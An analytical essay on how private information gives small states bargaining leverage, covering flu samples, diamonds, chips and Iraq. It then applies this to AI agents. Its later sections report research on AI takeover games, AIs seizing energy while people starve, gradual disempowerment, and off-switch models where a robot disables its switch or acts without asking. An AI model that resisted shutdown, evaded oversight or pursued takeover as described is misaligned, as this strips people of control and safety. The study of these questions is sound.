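Canadian publishers got nothing from Meta because it could do without their news. Small states face the same problem when they bargain with larger powers, but some control something the larger power cannot easily do without.

In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, Habeeb (1988) argues that judging a state's power in a negotiation mainly by its military strength is misleading. The result also depends on how far each side can get what it wants by acting alone, what alternatives each has to a deal, and how committed each is, meaning how much it cares about the outcome rather than whether it can bind itself. A state that is weak overall can therefore be strong on a single issue.

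One of Habeeb's cases is the dispute over cod between Britain and Iceland, a country of about 220,000 people. In 1975 Iceland claimed the fishing grounds within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and its patrol boats cut British trawlers' nets. Fish made up most of Iceland's exports, so it cared far more about the outcome than Britain did. Iceland also hosted a NATO base that it could threaten to close. Britain sent warships but accepted the limit in 1976.

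Unlike Iceland, which won without having a secret, the states below held data or know-how that others wanted. Most also had other leverage, so it is hard to tell how much the information helped.

### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

For about 50 years, countries had sent samples of new flu viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the viruses and prepare vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu at the end of 2006. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had provided, and Indonesia could not afford it, according to the virologist Malik Peiris, interviewed in *One world, one health*. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that the WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries'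 consent.

Foreign laboratories needed the samples to track how the virus was changing in Indonesia and to prepare a vaccine that matched it. But Indonesia also had the support of other developing countries, and it threatened to shut an American research unit in Jakarta. Its refusal to share samples also put its own people at risk, since an outbreak there would have reached them first. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal potentially dangerous for public health worldwide.

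Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but two years later governments were still deadlocked over whether the standard agreement for transferring samples should promise benefits in return and limit patents on the resulting products. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* reports that developing countries wanted both provisions and developed countries wanted neither.

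WHO member states agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Laboratories in the WHO's flu network now exchange samples under one standard agreement. A company outside the network that wants a sample must sign a binding contract with the WHO to provide benefits such as vaccines.

*15 years of PIP implementation* reports that, under the framework, the WHO has collected $350 million in contributions, supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 contracts with outside users. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Divided evenly, the money would come to about $4 million per country over the whole period. The vaccine promise may be worth much more, but no flu pandemic has tested it yet. In the 2009 pandemic, before the framework existed, the WHO distributed some vaccine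 to developing countries, though Peiris says there was not enough for everyone.

Indonesia took most of the criticism and shared the gains with countries that had never withheld anything. But its refusal produced a rule that keeps bringing benefits after the original dispute is over, which a better price for one batch of samples would not have done.

### When a gene sequence is enough

A virus's gene sequence is a text file that records its genetic code. A laboratory can use it to build the virus's genes, sometimes without receiving a sample. In 2013 Chinese scientists posted the sequences of a new bird flu, H7N9, and researchers in the United States made a candidate vaccine virus from synthetic DNA before a sample reached them. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the sequence's publication.

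A country can therefore lose control of a virus's sequence while still holding the frozen vial. Like the hospital with its archive of scans, it cannot charge more for a sample than a substitute would cost, and a published sequence can make the substitute very cheap. Companies still need real viruses for some tests, but not until later, and they can often get them from another country.

*Navigating the policy landscape* (2026) explains that the 2011 framework's definition of biological materials leaves out genetic sequences, so sequences are not covered by the same contracts as samples. The framework also applies only to flu.

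The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025, would go further. It aims for participating manufacturers to provide the WHO with 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. They missed their first deadline and in May 2026 gave themselves another year.

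*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries want the country that supplies a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, and to give access through national and regional institutions instead of a central store. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts, and both attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences so that others can trace their origin, though the identifier itself doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

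Countries disagree most about when the duty to share benefits should begin. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that requiring every user to accept full contract terms from the earliest stage of research would slow work and lead some users to bypass the system. Many poorer countries reply that they will have little left to bargain with once they have shared the data. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the talks in September 2026 asked for standard contracts with manufacturers. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, answered that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

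Some countries still threaten to withhold samples and sequences. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for an advocacy group, quotes a developing-country delegate who refused to accept a duty to share them while rich countries rejected access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. In November the member states told the WHO that they still aimed to finish the negotiations by May 2027.

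### Botswana learns what its diamonds are worth

Botswana's power over the diamond company De Beers comes mainly from owning the diamonds. The state grants the mining licences and owns half of Debswana, the joint venture that runs the country's largest mines. About 70% of De Beers' diamonds come from Botswana, according to IDEX Online's *Botswana will Double De Beers Stake to 30%*.

For decades, though, De Beers had the better information. Rough diamonds vary so much in size, colour and clarity that they have no standard price, and De Beers sold almost everything Debswana mined. In a 2011 agreement, Botswana won the right to sell 10% of Debswana's output through a state company, Okavango Diamond Company, and De Beers agreed to move its main sales from London to Botswana's capital, Gaborone. The state company's share rose to 25% in 2020. Okavango received a cross-section of the output, so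 the state could learn from the company's auctions what the rest was worth.

Suppose De Beers can resell a year's diamonds for either $1.3 billion or $1.1 billion, and only De Beers knows which. If De Beers refuses the state's price, the state can sell the diamonds elsewhere for $1 billion. If the state thinks the chance of the higher figure is 30%, asking for $1.3 billion would bring in $1.09 billion on average, so it should ask for $1.1 billion. De Beers, the larger party, then keeps $200 million in information rent whenever the higher figure is right. The state can reduce that rent by using its own auctions to learn the true figure, because it can then ask for the full $1.3 billion when De Beers can resell at that price.

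In 2023 Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, said that the country had learned from a glimpse of the diamond market that it was receiving less than it should, and he threatened to end the partnership with De Beers. Under the contract they signed in February 2025, the state company gets 30% of Debswana's output for five years, then 40% for five more, and 50% if they extend the deal. In return, the mining licences run until 2054. The auctions probably helped, but so did the fact that the old licences were due to expire in 2029, which gave De Beers a strong reason to settle.

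By then, diamond prices had plummeted. Fabricius (2026), in *Botswana*, dates the fall to late 2023 and attributes it mainly to cheaper laboratory-grown diamonds and weak demand from China. Diamonds had long made up about 70% of Botswana's exports and provided a third of government revenue, and the economy shrank by 2.8% in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. If prices fall by 40%, a state company that raises its share of the output from 25% to 30% sells only $18 of diamonds for every $25 it sold before.

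Botswana has since bargained for more control. The mining company Anglo American is selling its 85% stake in De Beers, and Botswana has the right to buy it first (Reuters, *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer*, 2026). Botswana used this position to negotiate an increase in its own stake from 15% to 30% under the proposed sale, which was not yet final in November (Motseta, *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*, 2026). The larger stake would give Botswana more influence over De Beers but also expose it further to the fall in demand.

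### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Its rivals Intel and Samsung can buy the same Dutch machines for printing circuits, but they have struggled to produce as many usable chips per wafer. Much of the difference comes from what TSMC's engineers have learned about adjusting more than a thousand production steps. American companies such as Nvidia and Apple depend on this skill, which gives the United States reasons both to protect Taiwan and to want the factories at home.

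Washington has leverage too, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and exports a great deal to the United States. President Trump has said that Taiwan "took" America's chip industry, which an American scholar rejects in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026). In January 2026, the two governments announced a deal under which the United States would lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit.

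The deal also rewards Taiwanese companies for moving production to the United States. While a company builds a chip plant there, it can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying special chip tariffs. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once the United States has the finished plant.

In July, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) credits to the January deal. Taiwan's economy ministry expected a further $20 billion, mainly from chip companies, their suppliers and makers of AI servers (Taipei Times, *Taiwan firms plan new US investment*, 2026). TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand U.S. advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together (Focus Taiwan, June 2026).

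TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona suggests that a company can move chipmaking skills abroad in about four years, even those that no manual can fully describe, by sending people who have them. TSMC announced the plant in 2020, delayed it for lack of skilled workers and sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help. Production began in late 2024, and a TSMC executive said that the share of usable chips in early production was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

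Taiwan tries to stay ahead by keeping the newest chipmaking methods at home. When TSMC announced its latest American investment, Taiwan's Cabinet said that the company's most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan. This protects Taiwan's leverage only as long as TSMC keeps improving and its customers need the newest chips. The government is also bargaining with know-how that belongs to TSMC, and the company's interests may differ from the government's.

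### Iraq's uncertain weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed most of its remaining weapons that year, some of them in secret and without full records, and then obstructed inspectors for years. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

A common explanation is that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, wanted to keep Iran guessing about whether he had weapons of mass destruction. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* traces this account to his interviews with the FBI after his capture and to an official American study, in which an Iraqi general spoke of "deterrence by doubt". According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, Saddam did believe that they had protected him before,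 by deterring the American-led coalition from advancing further in 1991.

The evidence that Saddam planned the ambiguity is weak. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) points out that the FBI interviewer, not Saddam, suggested that Iraq would have needed to rebuild its weapons programme to be safe from Iran. Saddam replied only that Iraq would have done what was necessary. In late 2002 Iraq also let inspectors return and formally declared that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep other countries uncertain.

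Whether or not the doubt was deliberate, Iraq could not remove it when it needed to. Suppose American officials had thought there was an 80% chance that Iraq had banned weapons, and had expected it to cooperate fully with inspectors 10% of the time if it had them and 40% of the time if it did not. Full cooperation would then have lowered their estimate only to 50%. As in Fearon's account of war, Iraq's denials could not settle the question, because it would also have denied having weapons if it had them. Iraq had destroyed some of the evidence that might have helped.

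Better proof might not have saved Saddam either, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998. Iraq's secret also differed from the other three states' assets in that the United States did not need Iraq's cooperation to profit from it. Doubt about the weapons made Iraq look more dangerous but gave no one a reason to pay it.

### How long the leverage lasted

| State | What it held | Other leverage | How long it helped | What weakened it |
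|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Virus samples | Allies, fear of a pandemic | Five years to a deal, which still applies | Gene sequences |
| Botswana | Diamonds, and later knowledge of their price | Mining licences, a stake in De Beers | Decades | Laboratory-grown diamonds, weak demand |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing skill | Existing factories, strategic location | Still strong in 2026 | Plants and trained staff abroad |
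| Iraq | Knowledge of its own weapons | Little | Did not prevent the 2003 invasion | Inability to prove it had disarmed |

In the first three cases, the stronger party took years to find or build a substitute, and the smaller state used that time to negotiate. Indonesia's talks took more than four years, so it would have got much less if vaccine makers could have replaced its samples within months. An AI agent that finds substitutes quickly would weaken two of Habeeb's conditions, because the larger party would have a better alternative and the smaller one would no longer control the outcome. The smaller party could not make up for this by caring more about the issue, and it would be in a worse position if it urgently needed a deal.

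More capable agents would still face some delays. No agent can read the sequence of a new virus that nobody outside the affected country has sampled, so that country has an advantage until the virus spreads. An agent might work out how TSMC adjusts its machines, but someone would still have to build the factory. But Botswana's price information would offer little protection against an agent that could value diamonds equally well from photographs, although the state would still own the mines. A small state that expects its information to lose value should seek lasting terms early, as Indonesia did through the WHO contracts.

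These cases probably make withholding look more successful than it usually is. Tufts Magazine describes researchers who examined many negotiations between small and large countries, noticed that some small countries had done surprisingly well, and then studied their tactics. Such a comparison can easily miss countries that used the same tactics and failed. For example, if 20 of 100 refusals succeeded, and researchers wrote up 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, two-thirds of the published cases would be successes.

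When a small state withholds information and gets what it asked for, the main reason may be that the larger state cared more about something else. An analysis of EU negotiations published on an LSE blog found that both strong and weak states were highly likely to make concessions when they wanted to win on different issues, and very unlikely to when they wanted to win on the same one.

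## Does private information matter if AI agents can take, or do without, what people hold?

Bargaining models assume that the stronger party needs the weaker party's consent and loses something if the weaker party refuses. The stronger party can take what it wants if it doesn't need consent, and it can do without an agreement if it loses nothing from a refusal.

The pump-seal firm's curing recipe, priced at $125,000 under an equal split, would sell for less if the manufacturer could steal it. Suppose theft would cost the manufacturer $40,000 and go unpunished. The firm would then lose $50,000 in business whether or not it sold the recipe, and a sale would save the manufacturer only the $40,000 that theft would cost. Splitting that saving equally sets the price at $20,000. The firm would agree to the sale and still end up $30,000 worse off than if the manufacturer had left it alone.

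Secrecy helps the firm here by making theft more expensive. The price is half what it would cost the manufacturer to steal the recipe, so the firm breaks even at a theft cost of $100,000.

### Trade or attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between people and AIs whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting AIs down or retraining them, and attacks by AIs include anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

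| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small deals, however, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and trading can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with rights might negotiate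 openly instead of hiding their goals.

The result depends heavily on how patient each side is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if d is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trading is worth only 3,000, so adding trades can't make up the difference. The condition is easy to meet if trades are minutes apart. With one trade a month, each side would have to discount the future by less than about 0.7% a year.

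Each side must also trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, both sides may still attack because neither wants to be caught unprepared. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. They argue that granting AI agents rights would signal that people intend to trade.

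### Who would enforce the law?

Judges and police can make a company honour its contract with an AI, but they may be unable to make a much stronger AI honour its side. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* argues that an AI beyond the control of the police and military would probably gain little from repeated cooperation with people, because it could copy itself to do their work, coerce them into doing it, or deal with other AIs. The article finds enforceable contracts more plausible when AIs are about as smart as people, or when powerful AIs enforce the contracts. If powerful AIs were the enforcers, people's property would depend on those AIs' goals.

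Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing. Their argument covers AIs that might win but would risk heavy losses. Rights could make such an AI more dangerous by letting it accumulate wealth, so Salib and Goldstein would grant them only on the condition that the AI not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy, partly because wars are more likely when each side is unsure how strong the other is.

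Because war destroys resources, people can get a share in a peaceful deal even if they would probably lose a fight. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40% from fighting, and both do better if they stay at peace and divide the 20% that war would destroy. The table changes the odds and assumes that the two sides split the resources saved by peace equally.

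| AIs' chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | AIs expect from war | People expect from war | People's share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% | 14% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A secret can therefore be useful even to people who are certain to lose, if it lets them destroy what the winner wants. Retreating armies have burned their own crops to keep them from the enemy, and people could erase the keys to data or machines. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. The threat works only if the AIs believe it, cannot get the keys first and cannot easily replace what the keys unlock. A false alarm could also trigger an automatic system and destroy the resources for everyone.

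### Why a stronger party might still trade

Even if an AI never takes anything by force, it may have no use for what people offer. The usual reason to expect trade anyway is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job, not on who does it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing the return herself, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

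This saving must also cover the cost of dealing with Betty. If explaining the accounts and checking the return takes Alice 15 minutes, she loses $250 in fees and is better off preparing the return herself. Suppose Alice then becomes ten times faster at tax returns, so her own takes three minutes and costs her $50 in lost fees. Betty can now charge at most $50, which may be too little to live on. If dealing with Betty takes five minutes, Alice will not hire her even if she works for free.

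Alice's other work may also become more valuable, which helps Betty. If Alice could earn $10,000 an hour and her tax return still took half an hour, she would pay Betty up to $5,000 to do it, less the cost of dealing with her. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Noah Smith, who expects human work to keep its value for this reason. His prediction depends on AIs improving faster at the work they value most than at the work people could do for them.

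AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. A chip shortage would give people an advantage, because they can work without chips. But people need energy to stay alive, so they would compete with AIs for it if it were scarce. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for example by developing fusion power.

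The pump-seal firm could lose its order in the same way. Once the manufacturer can make equivalent seals for $65,000, buying them from the firm creates a surplus of only $5,000. If negotiating with the firm and inspecting its seals costs $6,000, the manufacturer will make its own. Hiding its costs then hurts the firm by prolonging the negotiation. The firm might save the order by proving its costs immediately and offering a simple price.

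### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. People influence governments and markets by voting and buying, but also because these institutions cannot run without them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers for their labour. If AI replaces that labour, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

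This can happen without any AI attacking anyone. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to companies that don't, which can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but control less of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

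Suppose people own 90% of all capital and AIs own 10%. If people's capital grows by 5% a year and the AIs' by 10%, people are more than 11 times as rich after 50 years but own only 47% of the total. It is then harder for them to outbid AIs for land and energy.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett expected ample opportunity for people and AIs to trade to their mutual benefit, even if their goals differ. Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to offer if machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people could live off land, businesses and investments, much as retirees do now. He added that the law already protects individuals' property, even though any individual is far weaker than the rest of society combined.

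In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson also finds the economic argument unconvincing. He argues that people would still own capital and that superhuman AIs could invest it for them. If those AIs invested as well as any others, people's capital would not fall behind as it does in the example. But Davidson assumes that the AIs would not sabotage their owners, and he notes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital.

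Barnett's and Davidson's replies rely more on property rights than on private information. Those rights need a state to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state would keep serving people it no longer needed. The law protects a weak individual today partly because many other people want the same protection and the state depends on them. AIs might keep property law for dealings among themselves without extending it to people.

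Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence leave out conflict and collective action. People who see their influence shrinking may organise against it, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This makes an unopposed decline less likely. But strikes work best while employers still need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken unions for that reason. People would therefore have to secure legal protections before AI could replace them.

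### An agent that aims to serve people

If an AI agent's goal is to serve a person, what the person knows can give the agent a reason to ask before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

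Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the person, and only the person knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 1. If it defers, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, for an average of 3. The gain from deferring is the smaller of the average good the robot would forgo by switching itself off (3) and the average harm it would risk by acting (2).

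min(½ × 6, ½ × 4) = 2

The person's private knowledge is therefore worth 2 to the robot. Both want the same result, so this value does not come at the robot's expense, as an information rent would.

The robot has less reason to defer to the person if it can learn elsewhere whether the action is good. Suppose it has a clue that is equally accurate for good and bad actions. If the clue is right 60% of the time or less, asking the person is still worth 2. That value falls to 0.5 at 90% accuracy and 0.05 at 99%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn whether the action is good, and then decide for itself.

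People also make mistakes. If the robot gets no clue, it should defer as long as the person decides wrongly less than 40% of the time. If it gets a clue that is 99% accurate, it does better on average to ignore a person who errs independently 5% of the time. Similarly, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. The robot also stops asking sooner if asking carries a penalty, as in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026).

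The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

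| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the riskier version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though it is loyal and the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI ask less often.

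If the person could tell the AI which version the computer runs, the AI would run the code only when it matched that version, and the average would rise to 2. The person would gain by giving up the secret, though the AI would no longer need to ask. If the agent secretly worked for someone else, however, telling it the version could cost the person money.
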